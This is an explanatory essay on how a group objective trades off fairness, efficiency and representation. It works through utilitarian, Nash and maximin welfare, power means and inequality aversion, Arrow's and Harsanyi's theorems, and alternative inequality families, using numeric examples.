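# Learning how a group should trade off fairness, efficiency and representation

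## What a group objective is and where the trade-off lies

A group objective is a rule for ranking outcomes by how well they serve a group as a whole. A ministry applies one, knowingly or not, whenever it chooses between a policy that helps some people a great deal and one that helps everyone a little. Members of a group rarely all prefer the same option, so the rule has to specify how much gain to one person makes up for a loss to another. Welfare economics and social choice theory study such rules and offer many candidates, but it is harder to find out which one suits a given group.

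When a natural disaster cuts off power, crisis managers can send repair crews to the cities first. This restores power to more households sooner but may leave rural areas without it for a very long time. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, start from the intuition that the people in greatest need deserve some priority, but that there is a limit to how much efficiency should be given up for them. Most people would probably agree with this, but they disagree about exactly where to set the limit.

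### Utilities and the rules that rank them

Utility is a number for how well an outcome serves one person. It may stand for profit, an avoided cost or some other benefit. A utility vector lists everyone's utilities under one outcome, so (9, 1) means the first person gets 9 and the second gets 1. A social welfare function ranks outcomes for the group by turning each vector into a single score. The economist Abram Bergson introduced the term in 1938 to get economists to state their value judgements precisely.

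Efficiency is the total (or average) utility that an outcome produces. Economists also use the word in a weaker sense, calling an outcome Pareto-efficient when no available alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Usually, many outcomes are Pareto-efficient.

Fairness is concern for how utility is spread among individuals. It usually enters as extra priority for the worse off inside a social welfare function that still rewards a gain to anybody. The reason is that minimising an inequality index can neglect the worst off or favour a decision that leaves everyone worse off. One such index is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and rises towards 1 as one person comes to hold everything. Chen and Hooker object that minimising inequality gives no particular priority to the disadvantaged, since reducing inequality among millionaires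 can count for as much as a transfer that helps the very poor. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, a tutorial for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, give a starker case, in which one decision imposes losses of 1 and 2 on two people and another imposes a loss of 3 on each. The Gini coefficient is 1/6 for the first decision and 0 for the second, so the index favours the second, even though both people lose more under it.

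### One choice, worked through

Take two people and three policies.

| Policy | First person | Second person | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 4 |
| C | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 17.64 | 4.2 |

Utilitarian welfare ranks policies by the sum of utilities and picks A. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, ranks them by the product and picks B. Maximin welfare, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, ranks them by the smallest utility and picks C. All three policies are Pareto-efficient, so that criterion doesn't rule any of them out. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) says that decision-makers without an explicit rule choose among such policies "without clear guidance on how to weigh the trade-offs".

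The sum, the product and the minimum belong to one family, the power means:

M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the utilities, which must be positive, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1. If everyone counts equally, each weight is 1/n, and an exponent p of 1 gives the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum. As p goes to −∞, the score approaches the smallest utility. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, so the weighted product u₁^w₁ × … × uₙ^wₙ is used instead. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) adopts this family partly because it is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms.

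A smaller exponent p means more concern for the worse off. Inequality aversion, defined as ε = 1 − p, increases with that concern. Utilitarian welfare has ε = 0, Nash welfare has ε = 1 and maximin welfare has ε = infinity. A negative ε would favour the better off. Chen and Hooker write the family in terms of ε, and so does *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which uses it to judge how well generative AI tools serve a whole population of users.

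When everyone has the same utility, a power mean equals that utility whatever ε is. The score of an unequal outcome is therefore the utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. Policy C gives everyone 4.2, so it scores 4.2 at every ε. The scores of A and B fall as ε rises, and A's falls much faster.

| ε | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.000 | 4.500 | 4.200 | A |
| 0.5 | 4.000 | 4.486 | 4.200 | B |
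| 1 | 3.000 | 4.472 | 4.200 | B |
| 2 | 1.800 | 4.444 | 4.200 | B |
| 14 | 1.055 | 4.202 | 4.200 | B |
| 15 | 1.051 | 4.190 | 4.200 | C |
| infinity | 1.000 | 4.000 | 4.200 | C |

To find where B overtakes A, set the two scores equal, with equal weights:

9^(1−ε) + 1^(1−ε) = 5^(1−ε) + 4^(1−ε)

At ε = 0.26 the left side is 6.083 and the right side is 6.080, so A is slightly better. At ε = 0.27 they are 5.973 and 5.989, so B is better. The same calculation for B and C gives a crossing at about 14.1. Policy A is best for ε below about 0.26, C for ε above about 14.1, and B in between.

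The second threshold is so large because of how much the first person loses for each unit the second gains. Moving from A to B takes 4 units from the first person and gives 3 to the second, a loss of 1.33 units per unit gained. Moving from B to C takes 0.8 and gives 0.2, a loss of 4 per unit gained. Chen and Hooker give the largest loss that a social welfare function in this family allows, assuming equal weights: for a small gain to a person at utility uᵢ, a better-off person at uⱼ may lose up to (uⱼ/uᵢ)^ε times as much. With ε = 1, which is Nash welfare, that limit is 9 units per unit gained at A but only 1.25 at B, far below the 4 that the move to C requires. The limit also shrinks towards one to one as the two people's utilities converge, so only an extreme ε favours moving all the way to C.

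The width of B's band makes ε harder to learn from people's choices. If a person picks B, we can rule out that they care only about the total or almost only about the worst off, but we learn almost nothing about where they fall in between.

All of this assumes interpersonal comparability, meaning that one person's utility can be measured against another's. Suppose the second person's utilities were recorded on a scale ten times as fine, making the policies' utilities (9, 10), (5, 40) and (4.2, 42). Nobody is better or worse off, but C now has the highest sum and A the highest minimum. B still has the highest product, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten. An estimate of ε can therefore be no more reliable than the common scale used to compare people's utilities.

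Engineers already choose between these rules. Hall and colleagues describe a grid operator who must cut the output of several solar producers because the local lines cannot carry it all. The operator can minimise the total energy lost, minimise the largest cut, or maximise the product of the amounts that the producers may still feed in. Minimising the total loss suits a mandate for renewable energy, while minimising the largest cut suits a mandate for non-discriminatory access. Maximising the product ensures that no producer is shut out completely, which addresses a concern about scaring off investors.

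### Why representation needs more than utilities

Representation requires that every sufficiently large like-minded section of a group get a share of what is decided. A utility vector doesn't record who agrees with whom, so it can't show whether this requirement is met. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019) proves this with two small elections.

In both elections, eight voters fill twenty seats. Each voter approves any number of candidates, and a voter's utility is the number of approved candidates who win. The voters split into two halves of four voters each, and no candidate has supporters in both. On the usual idea of proportionality, each half should therefore decide ten seats.

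In the first election, each half has two candidates whom all four of its members approve, and otherwise splits into two pairs with separate favourites. Ten seats for each half then give every voter a utility of 6. In the second election, the left half's four members agree on six candidates and each also has one personal favourite, so ten seats give each of them a utility of 7. The right half has no candidate whom all four members approve and again splits into two pairs, so its ten seats give each member a utility of 5.

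What makes the proof work is that both utility vectors are available in both elections, at different divisions of the seats:

| | Seats (left, right) that give everyone 6 | Seats (left, right) that give the left half 7 each and the right half 5 each |
|---|---|---|
| First election | 10, 10 | 12, 8 |
| Second election | 6, 14 | 10, 10 |

Equal shares of the seats require ranking the first utility vector higher in one election and the second higher in the other. No social welfare function can do this, whatever its ε, because a rule that depends only on utilities must rank the two vectors the same way in both elections.

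One could reasonably judge the second election by utilities, since an outcome of 6 for everyone is more equal and has the same total. But that outcome gives the left half only six of the twenty seats, because its members agree with each other and so need fewer seats to be satisfied. Whether the unequal utilities or the disproportionate seats are the real injustice is a question about values, which measuring ε cannot answer. The proof also covers only demanding forms of proportionality. Peters and Skowron point out that Thorvald Thiele's rule from the 1890s uses utilities alone and still meets a weaker guarantee for like-minded voters.

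### Weights, ε and constraints

Learning a group objective may therefore require learning several things. The weights w₁ to wₙ set how much each person counts. Hall and colleagues list what unequal weights can represent, including ownership shares, access rights, priority levels and the number of individuals behind each party. Inequality aversion sets how much it matters that somebody is badly off, regardless of who it is. Constraints are guarantees that must be met even if breaking them would raise the total, such as a floor under everyone's utility or the ten seats for each half of the electorate.

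If an official picks policy B, we cannot infer her objective from that choice alone. She may weigh both people equally and have ε = 1. She may care only about the total but count the second person double, which gives A a score of 3.67, B 4.33 and C 4.2. Or she may care only about the total, count both people equally and refuse to let anyone fall below 2, which rules out A and leaves B ahead of C. With ε at 0, changing the weights alone can produce any of the three choices: A when the second person's weight is below 4/7, B when it is between 4/7 and 0.8, and C when it is above 0.8.

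More choices can distinguish these explanations. If the two people swap places, the official chooses between (1, 9) and (4, 5). She picks (4, 5) if she has ε = 1 and equal weights or if she is enforcing a floor, but (1, 9) if she counts the second person double. Raising the first person's 9 in the original policy A to 21 separates the first two explanations. With ε = 1 and equal weights she switches to A, because its product of 21 beats B's 20, whereas with a floor of 2 she keeps choosing B however large the first number grows.

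Economists who study taxes and public projects often use a welfare weight, the value placed on one more unit for one person relative to one more unit for another. In the power mean, the welfare weight of person i relative to person j is (wᵢ/wⱼ) × (uⱼ/uᵢ)^ε. Because this combines the personal weights w with the inequality aversion ε, a high welfare weight may mean that i counts for more, or that i is worse off and ε is high.

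### Why so few people write it down

Governments have mostly not stated their welfare weights, even when officially invited to. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu, 2026) examined 907 benefit–cost analyses from the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, dated 2016 to 2020. Five of them used distributional weights, which count a pound differently depending on who receives it. All five were British. In its guidance, the Treasury had asked British analysts since 2003 to justify leaving such weights out. Four of the five analyses concerned subsidised energy bills or the minimum wage, which are policies meant to redistribute money, and the fifth did not disclose its weights. The sample excludes most tax and spending decisions, where weights may be more common.

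An analysis without weights assumes that an extra pound does the same good whoever receives it. By contrast, one British assessment of energy subsidies gave a pound a weight of 5.3 in the poorest tenth of households and 0.3 in the richest, a ratio of nearly 18. The British guidance derives these weights from the idea that an extra pound adds more to a poor person's utility than to a rich person's. The weights therefore convert money into utility, and do not specify ε as defined above. Any priority for people with low utility would be additional. Studies that measure inequality aversion over incomes often mix this priority with the greater value of money to poorer people.

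In most decisions, someone makes the trade-off in their head. The UK government's current appraisal manual, *The Green Book (2026)*, defines value for money as a "balanced judgement" in which the distribution of costs and benefits is one factor among several, but the definition includes no formula for the balance. Hall and colleagues report that engineers mostly follow the norms and conventions of their industry. According to *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, machine learning researchers who train systems for several stakeholders typically assume one social welfare function at the start.

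Part of the reason is that ε means little to the people who would have to choose it. Chen and Hooker complain that it has no apparent interpretation outside the formula. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) describes the usual workaround, which is to solve the problem for several values of ε, compute a fairness index for each solution and see whether any of them is a satisfactory balance. Deciding what counts as satisfactory still requires a value judgement.

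Researchers are therefore interested in learning the objective from people's decisions. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that a learned social welfare function could be used to understand a decision-maker's priorities, or to imitate a good decision-maker in new cases. One of their examples is a US nonprofit that allocates donated food to hundreds of recipient organisations. Donors, volunteers, dispatchers and recipients all have a stake in where a donation goes, and the staff decide case by case. The staff could use a function fitted to these decisions to see what they have been favouring, or to get suggestions for where the next donation should go.

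Their other example is the closures that American health officials ordered during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing schools helped medically vulnerable people but arguably harmed students and parents a good deal. Pardeshi and colleagues assume that the officials were acting in the public interest and roughly maximising a social welfare function, and ask which function the officials had in mind.

British experience gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* found that "a lack of clearly stated objectives" from the government had limited the usefulness of its scientific advice. The Inquiry's press notice, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, adds that governments did not examine seriously enough what school closures would do to children's education and health. If officials barely considered an effect, their decisions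 don't reflect a judgement about how much it matters. A function fitted to those decisions would still produce a weight for it, and the oversight would probably show up as a low weight on children.

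## What axioms settle about adding up welfare, and what they leave open

A function fitted to officials' decisions reproduces the officials' oversights. In another approach, economists and philosophers write down axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable rule should meet, and prove which rules meet them all.

### Why rankings are not enough

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked for a rule that turns people's rankings of the options into one ranking for the group. He imposed five conditions, given here in the modern form used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014):

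- The rule handles every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y (the Pareto condition).
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two options (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group ranking always matches.

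Majority voting fails the second condition. If three people rank three options xyz, yzx and zxy, two prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least two people and at least three options.

The proof shows how power shrinks to one person. A set of people is decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the set does, whatever anyone else thinks. The Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive. Suppose a decisive set is split in two, where everyone in the first half ranks x above both y and z, and everyone in the second half ranks both x and z above y. The whole set prefers x to y, so the group does too. If the group also ranks x above z, it agrees with the first half on that pair, whatever everyone else thinks of it. If not, the group ranks z at least as high as x and therefore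 above y, which agrees with the second half, again whatever everyone else thinks of that pair. The Pareto and independence conditions together extend that half's power from one pair to every other pair, so the half is itself decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive set of one person, who is a dictator.

Arrow restricted the rule to rankings because he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes him. Amartya Sen traced the problem to this restriction. The three policies from before give two people utilities of (9, 1) under A, (5, 4) under B and (4.2, 4.2) under C. The first person ranks them A, B, C and the second ranks them C, B, A. Nobody could tell from these rankings that moving from B to C lowers the first person's utility by 0.8 and raises the second's by only 0.2.

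In 1970 Sen extended Arrow's framework so that the social choice rule could use utility numbers. He found that even if we know one change is worth four times as much to a person as another, Arrow's impossibility result still holds unless we can also compare utility between people.

### What each rule needs us to compare

Sen asked which changes to the utility numbers should leave the ranking of policies unchanged. If a feature of the numbers has no meaning, changing it shouldn't affect the ranking, just as a ranking of objects by length shouldn't depend on whether they are measured in inches or centimetres. The table applies four changes to the policies and shows which policy each rule then picks.

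| Change to the utilities | A | B | C | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 1 | 5, 4 | 4.2, 4.2 | A | B | C |
| Square root of everyone's | 3, 1 | 2.24, 2 | 2.05, 2.05 | B | B | C |
| Add 5 to the second person's | 9, 6 | 5, 9 | 4.2, 9.2 | A | A | A |
| Multiply the second person's by 10 | 9, 10 | 5, 40 | 4.2, 42 | C | B | A |
| Add 20 to everyone's | 29, 21 | 25, 24 | 24.2, 24.2 | A | A | C |

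The minimum still picks C after the square root, because any change that preserves the order of utilities across people leaves the worst-off person worst off. The minimum requires only comparisons of levels, such as "the second person under A is worse off than the first person under C". The product's choice also survives the square root, but adding 20 to everyone's utility, which preserves the order too, changes that choice from B to A. Hall and colleagues report the corresponding theorem. If only levels are comparable, Pareto, independence, continuity and equal treatment admit only rules that depend on a single position in the order, such as the worst off, the median or the best off. Also requiring that a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person never does harm leaves only the minimum.

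If the second person's utilities all rise by 5, A still has the highest total, since every policy's total rises by 5. Using the sum requires comparing gains and losses between people, but not utility levels. When gains are comparable and levels are not, only weighted sums satisfy Pareto, independence and continuity.

Changing the unit in which one person's utility is measured doesn't affect how the product ranks policies, but moving that person's zero can. To prevent this, we have to measure each person's utility as a gain over a fixed benchmark outcome. With a benchmark of (0, 0), adding 5 to the second person's utilities moves the benchmark to (0, 5), so the gains don't change and B again has the higher product. This relaxes Arrow's independence condition slightly, because the ranking of two policies now also depends on how people fare at the benchmark. Without that relaxation, if utilities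 can't be compared between people, Arrow's conditions again allow only a dictatorship.

Intermediate values of ε need the strongest assumptions about how utility is measured. As the last row shows for ε = 1, adding the same amount to everyone can change the ranking, so a power mean between the sum and the minimum needs a meaningful zero of utility. Nash welfare can take its zeros from the benchmark, but the other intermediate rules also need levels and gains to be comparable across people. In 1978 Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers studied the case where levels and gains are comparable but the zero is arbitrary. They proved that only two kinds of rule satisfy a slightly stronger form of Arrow's conditions, equal treatment, a weak requirement of equity, and the condition that people who are indifferent between the options don't affect the choice: the sum, ties aside, and the minimum with ties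 broken by the second worst off, then the third, and so on. A researcher who reports that people have an ε of 1.5 has therefore assumed that utility has a natural zero, which is plausible for years of life but much less so for happiness.

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even when people's welfare levels and gains can both be compared, the rules that remain must ignore a range of distributional issues. This is a further reason for caution about using such comparisons to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

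### Harsanyi's case for the sum

John Harsanyi reached the sum by a different route, through choices under risk. If a person ranks lotteries over outcomes consistently enough, we can give each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average number. These are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, after the mathematician and the economist who worked out the consistency conditions, which are called the axioms of expected utility theory. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the premises of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem in this form:

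1. Each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking, of what is better for the group, obeys them too.
3. If a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that a weighted sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities determines the overall ranking. The third premise implies that two lotteries with the same expected utility for every person are equally good overall, so overall goodness depends only on the list of expected utilities. A fair coin toss between two outcomes gives each person an expected utility midway between their utilities in those outcomes. By the second premise, its overall score is the midpoint of the two outcomes' overall scores. A function that preserves midpoints is linear, so it is a weighted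 sum plus a constant. The third premise also makes every weight positive.

Suppose a coin toss decides between policy A, which gives (9, 1), and its mirror image, which gives (1, 9). Each person expects 5, just as if everyone got 5 for certain, so the toss is as good overall as (5, 5). If A and its mirror image are equally good, the toss is also as good as A. Then (9, 1) is as good as (5, 5), so ε must be 0.

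The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have an arbitrary unit, so the weights have no meaning until someone compares welfare between people. Depending on the weights, the sum can be highest under A, B or C, so the theorem alone doesn't determine which policy to choose.

Harsanyi's second argument does supply equal weights. He held that a moral judgement is one a rational person would make if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society, and so had no reason to favour one position. Behind this veil of ignorance, policy A offers an even chance of 9 or 1, which averages 5, while B is worth 4.5 and C 4.2. A person who maximises expected utility picks A, and in general ranks policies by average utility.

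### Whether fair chances matter

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. Suppose two people have equal claims to one indivisible treatment. Giving it to either person is equally good, so the axioms of expected utility theory imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first. Diamond objected that the toss is better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

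Utilitarians have two main replies. The philosopher John Broome counts the unfairness as a harm to the person who never had a chance, which lowers that person's utility in the outcome without a toss, so the sum can favour the toss. This preserves the theorem, but it puts moral judgements about fairness into the utilities that the theorem was supposed to combine. The other reply is that Diamond's reasoning would justify endless tosses. Once the coin has picked the first person, giving them the treatment is again a certainty, so a second toss again looks fairer. Defenders of fair chances can answer that the second person has already had their chance. This fits common sense, but it makes the value of an outcome depend on its history, which expected utility theory in its usual form leaves out.

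An official who applies an ε above zero to these utilities has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises, and she can choose which. If her ε is 1, she can apply it to people's expected utilities, so that the toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) counts as (5, 5) and scores 5, while either outcome for certain scores 3. This agrees with Diamond and breaks the second premise. Or she can score each final outcome and take the average, which gives the toss a score of 3. She then prefers (4.9, 4.9) for certain, although both people expect more from the toss, and this breaks the third premise. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality of wellbeing for its own sake has a principled reason to reject that premise. Anyone measuring ε where outcomes are uncertain has to specify which version they are measuring.

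### Whether the utilities measure wellbeing

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, accepted the mathematics but questioned whether it is about wellbeing. Utilitarians want to add up wellbeing, but von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are numbers that represent how someone ranks lotteries, and they may not be proportional to wellbeing. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that Broome calls this "the standard objection".

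Suppose the numbers in policies A, B and C measure wellbeing, and both people are cautious, so that each ranks lotteries by the average square root of their own wellbeing. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that we should add the square roots, assuming equal weights. The totals are 4 for A, 4.24 for B and 4.10 for C, so B ranks first. A power mean of wellbeing with ε = 0.5 gives the same ranking. If both people were more cautious, the theorem would imply a higher ε. The theorem therefore fixes ε at 0 only for the numbers that represent how each person ranks lotteries, which here are the square roots, and not for the wellbeing that most people care about.

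Defenders have tried to close the gap in several ways. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) add assumptions to the theorem so that its conclusion can be read as utilitarian. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, examines a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse that uses formal measurement theory. He grants that Broome and Risse identify a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but doesn't think their proposal rescues Harsanyi's conclusion.

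Greaves argues that the objection has less substance than it seems. Before decision theory, she suggests, people could say that one life went better than another, but "wellbeing" did not refer to any precise scale on which one gain is twice another. Harsanyi was therefore free to define such a scale from choices under risk, since there was no rival quantity to confuse it with. If she is right, the case for adding up welfare rests partly on the choice of scale. People can still disagree about how much priority the worse off deserve, because they can dispute whether attitudes to risk are the right way to set that scale.

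### Rawls's reading of the veil

John Rawls also placed people behind a veil of ignorance, but denied that they should assign equal probabilities to the positions they might occupy. He argued that they are choosing the basic institutions of their society, have no basis for estimating the odds, and may have to live with a result they find intolerable. He concluded that they would make the worst position as good as possible. By that reasoning, they would choose C from our three policies, although Rawls compared people by what he called primary goods, such as income and opportunities, rather than by utility.

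Harsanyi replied that maximin is a poor guide to uncertain choices, since anyone who always guarded against the worst case could never cross a street. Maximin also rules out any gain to others, however large, that leaves the worst off even slightly worse off, so it ranks (4.2, 4.2) above (1,000, 4.1). Rawls could answer the first objection because he proposed maximin only for this one exceptional choice, not for everyday risks, but the second is harder to answer.

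Both men accept the veil as a test of impartiality, but they get opposite values of ε from it, zero and infinity, because they disagree about how a rational person chooses without knowing the odds. The thought experiment itself doesn't settle which value is right. Experimenters have since put paid participants behind artificial veils to see what they choose.

### How the axioms lead to the power means

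A different set of axioms constrains the form of the rule but leaves open how it should treat inequality. The derivation below assumes at least three people, positive utilities on a common scale with a meaningful zero, and a smooth social welfare function.

1. **Monotonicity.** Welfare rises whenever one person's utility rises and nobody's falls.
2. **Separability.** People whose utility is the same under both outcomes don't affect the ranking. The rate at which we may trade the first person's utility for the second's therefore can't depend on the third person's. A theorem of Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman shows that the ranking must then come from a sum, f₁(u₁) + … + fₙ(uₙ), in which each function f is increasing.
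3. **Symmetry.** Swapping two people's utilities changes nothing, so the same function f applies to everyone.
4. **Scale invariance.** Multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number k leaves the ranking alone. Write f′(u) for the value of a small gain to a person at utility u. The value of that gain relative to the same gain at utility 1 is g(u) = f′(u)/f′(1). Because multiplying both utilities by k must not change this ratio, f′(ku)/f′(k) = f′(u)/f′(1), which gives g(ku) = g(k) × g(u). Only powers of u behave like this, so g(u) = u^(−ε) for some constant ε.
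5. **Adding up.** Summing the small gains gives f(u) = u^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or log u when ε = 1. If we also require that the score of an equal outcome be the utility that everyone has, the result is the power mean.

*Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) proves a version for groups of different sizes, using weaker assumptions than earlier proofs. In this version, the symmetry axiom applies only to groups with equal weights, and splitting a group into two parts with the same utility must not change the score.

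So far ε could be negative, which would favour the better off. The Pigou–Dalton principle rules that out by holding that moving some utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one does no harm, as long as the transfer doesn't go past equality. (Many survey respondents reject transfers of this kind.) A small transfer from a person at uⱼ to a person at the lower level uᵢ changes the sum in proportion to uᵢ^(−ε) − uⱼ^(−ε), which is never negative if and only if ε is zero or more.

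When a transfer changes (9, 1) to (8, 2), the sum of squares, which the rule compares at ε = −1, falls from 82 to 68. The total, which it compares at ε = 0, stays at 10, and the product, which it compares at ε = 1, rises from 9 to 16. Cousins shows that, given the other axioms, a much milder principle is enough, namely that some transfer from the best off to the worst off does no harm.

Further axioms can narrow the range, but they pull in different directions. Cousins works out several, restated here in terms of ε:

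| Further requirement | Values of ε that remain |
|---|---|
| Some transfer from the best off to the worst off does positive good | Above 0 |
| Every transfer that reduces inequality in the Pigou–Dalton sense does positive good | Above 0 but not infinite |
| Any person's gain counts, even while someone else has zero utility | Below 1 |
| Welfare falls to zero as any one person's utility falls to zero | 1 or more |
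| One person's utility, however large, cannot raise welfare without limit | Above 1 |

The third and fourth requirements contradict each other, though each has some merit. At ε = 1, the outcomes (0, 5) and (0, 500) score the same, so if one person has zero, everyone else's gains count for nothing. Below 1, a large enough gain to one person can make up for leaving another with nothing. The last requirement addresses the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that benefits so much from resources that maximizing total welfare would give it everything. At ε = 2, the score of (1, x) stays below 2 however large x becomes. The axioms were supposed to resolve disagreement about how to treat someone who has almost nothing, but choosing among them requires taking a position on that same question.

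### Relative, absolute and rank-based aversion

Scale invariance is the most disputable step in the derivation. The Grenelle agreements, which ended a general strike in France in May 1968, raised all pay by 13%. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's description of labourers on 80 pounds a month receiving 10 more while executives on 800 received 100 more. Radicals felt cheated because the gap had grown. Under a scale-invariant rule, inequality is unchanged because the executives still earn ten times as much as the labourers.

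Kolm's alternative replaces scale invariance with the requirement that adding the same amount to everyone leave the ranking alone. The resulting family is

K = −(1/ε) × log[(e^(−εu₁) + … + e^(−εuₙ))/n]

where ε again runs from 0, the average, to infinity, the minimum. The power means are often called the Atkinson family, after Anthony Atkinson, who applied them to incomes in 1970. The Gini family, which Weymark put in general form in 1981, instead sorts people from worst off to best off and gives each position a fixed weight, with the largest weights at the bottom. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, build an algorithm that can share out resources under any of the three families, but the user has to choose the family and its parameters.

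The families differ in how much a better-off person at uⱼ may lose for each unit gained by a worse-off person at uᵢ, for small changes and equal weights:

| Family | Largest loss per unit gained | Ranking unchanged by |
|---|---|---|
| Atkinson (relative) | (uⱼ/uᵢ)^ε | Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number |
| Kolm (absolute) | e^(ε(uⱼ − uᵢ)) | Adding the same amount to everyone's utility |
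| Gini (rank-based) | The ratio of the two positions' weights | Either change |

With ε = 1 and two people whose utilities are 1 and 2, the Atkinson limit is 2 and the Kolm limit is about 2.7. If we multiply both utilities by ten, the Atkinson limit is still 2, but the Kolm limit exceeds 22,000. Kolm's ε depends on the unit in which we measure utility, so we cannot infer the value of ε in one family from an estimate of 1 in the other.

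The Gini family gives up separability instead. For example, three people's utilities might have weights of 5, 3 and 1, from the worst off up, and a change might move two of the people from utilities of (4, 10) to (5, 8). The change raises the score from 22 to 23 if the third person is at 0, but lowers it from 70 to 69 if the third person is at 20. Whether the change is an improvement therefore depends on the utility of someone it doesn't affect. This may appeal to someone who thinks fairness is about a person's place in society, but it won't appeal to someone who thinks fairness is about how badly off a person is.

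### When inequality aversion depends on how much there is

All three families keep the parameter fixed, but Echenique and colleagues argue that in medical practice it changes with the circumstances. In normal times hospitals tend to treat the sickest first, but official standards for emergencies give priority to patients who are more likely to survive. New York State's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic made saving the most lives the primary goal. When floodwater cut off Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, staff began by evacuating patients who could walk and evacuated the critically ill last.

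A policy that simply switches between two rules can contradict itself. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients, whose chances of survival without it are 10% and 50%. The ventilator doubles the chance of whoever gets it. Giving it to the stronger patient produces chances of 10% and 100%, an average of 0.55. Giving it to the weaker produces 20% and 50%, a minimum of 0.2. Suppose also that the hospital maximises the average in a crisis, defined as welfare below 0.4, and the minimum otherwise. The crisis rule then produces welfare of 0.55, which is not a crisis, while the normal rule produces 0.2, which is, so each rule leads to the situation in which the hospital should have used the other.

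Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the welfare level which sets the rule also be the level that the rule produces. In their simplest version, welfare v is a mixture of the average and the minimum in which the weight on the minimum is v itself:

v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum

Solving for v gives average/(1 + average − minimum). The stronger patient now gets the ventilator, with a score of 0.379 against 0.304.

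In a large population with the same survival chances, whether to treat the weak or the strong first depends on the share of patients who are weak and the number of ventilators. With ventilators for 60% of patients, the better choice switches from the weak to the strong when 20% of patients are weak. If 10% are weak, treating the weak first scores 0.474 and treating the strong first scores 0.458. If 30% are weak, the scores are 0.412 and 0.430, so the strong go first. With ventilators for 30% of patients, the switch comes at about 16%.

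The underlying axiom is half of scale invariance. If an unequal outcome is better than an equal one, it must remain better when everyone's utility shrinks in proportion, but not necessarily when everyone's utility grows in proportion. Echenique and colleagues also characterise the opposite case, in which priority for the worst off rises as society gets poorer. One of their examples is Indonesia, which directed scholarships to its poorest students during the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Similarly, someone might prefer two incomes of $50,000 to incomes of $95,000 and $25,000, but prefer incomes of $190,000 and $50,000 to two incomes of $100,000.

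The income example may reflect how money turns into utility more than it reflects aversion to inequality in utility itself. The triage example avoids that problem by treating survival chances as the utilities, but doctors who change their priorities in an emergency could still be following a fixed rule under new constraints. When there are too few ventilators to treat all the weak patients, the lowest survival chance is the same whoever gets them, so even a small concern for the total favours the strong. The theory establishes that a varying aversion to inequality can be consistent. If people's aversion does vary, an ε estimated in ordinary times could be wrong in a crisis, and researchers would have to learn a whole curve instead of one number.

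### Whether Nash welfare avoids the trade-off

In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that there is a right rate at which to trade fairness against efficiency. People often recommend Nash welfare as a good compromise between fairness and efficiency. Elokda and colleagues call this misleading, because trading one person's gain against another's loss assumes we can compare the two. Nash welfare compares each person's gains only with that person's own benchmark, so in their view it expresses fairness and efficiency together, without trading one for the other.

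Their example is access to a fast lane on a motorway. Two drivers have the same average urgency, but one is often in a mild hurry, while the other is rarely in a hurry but desperate when it happens. Giving the second driver priority on those rare days is efficient, and it also seems fair because that driver asks for so little the rest of the time. We don't need to know whose urgency is greater in absolute terms. A rule that relied on absolute urgency would also reward drivers for exaggerating it.

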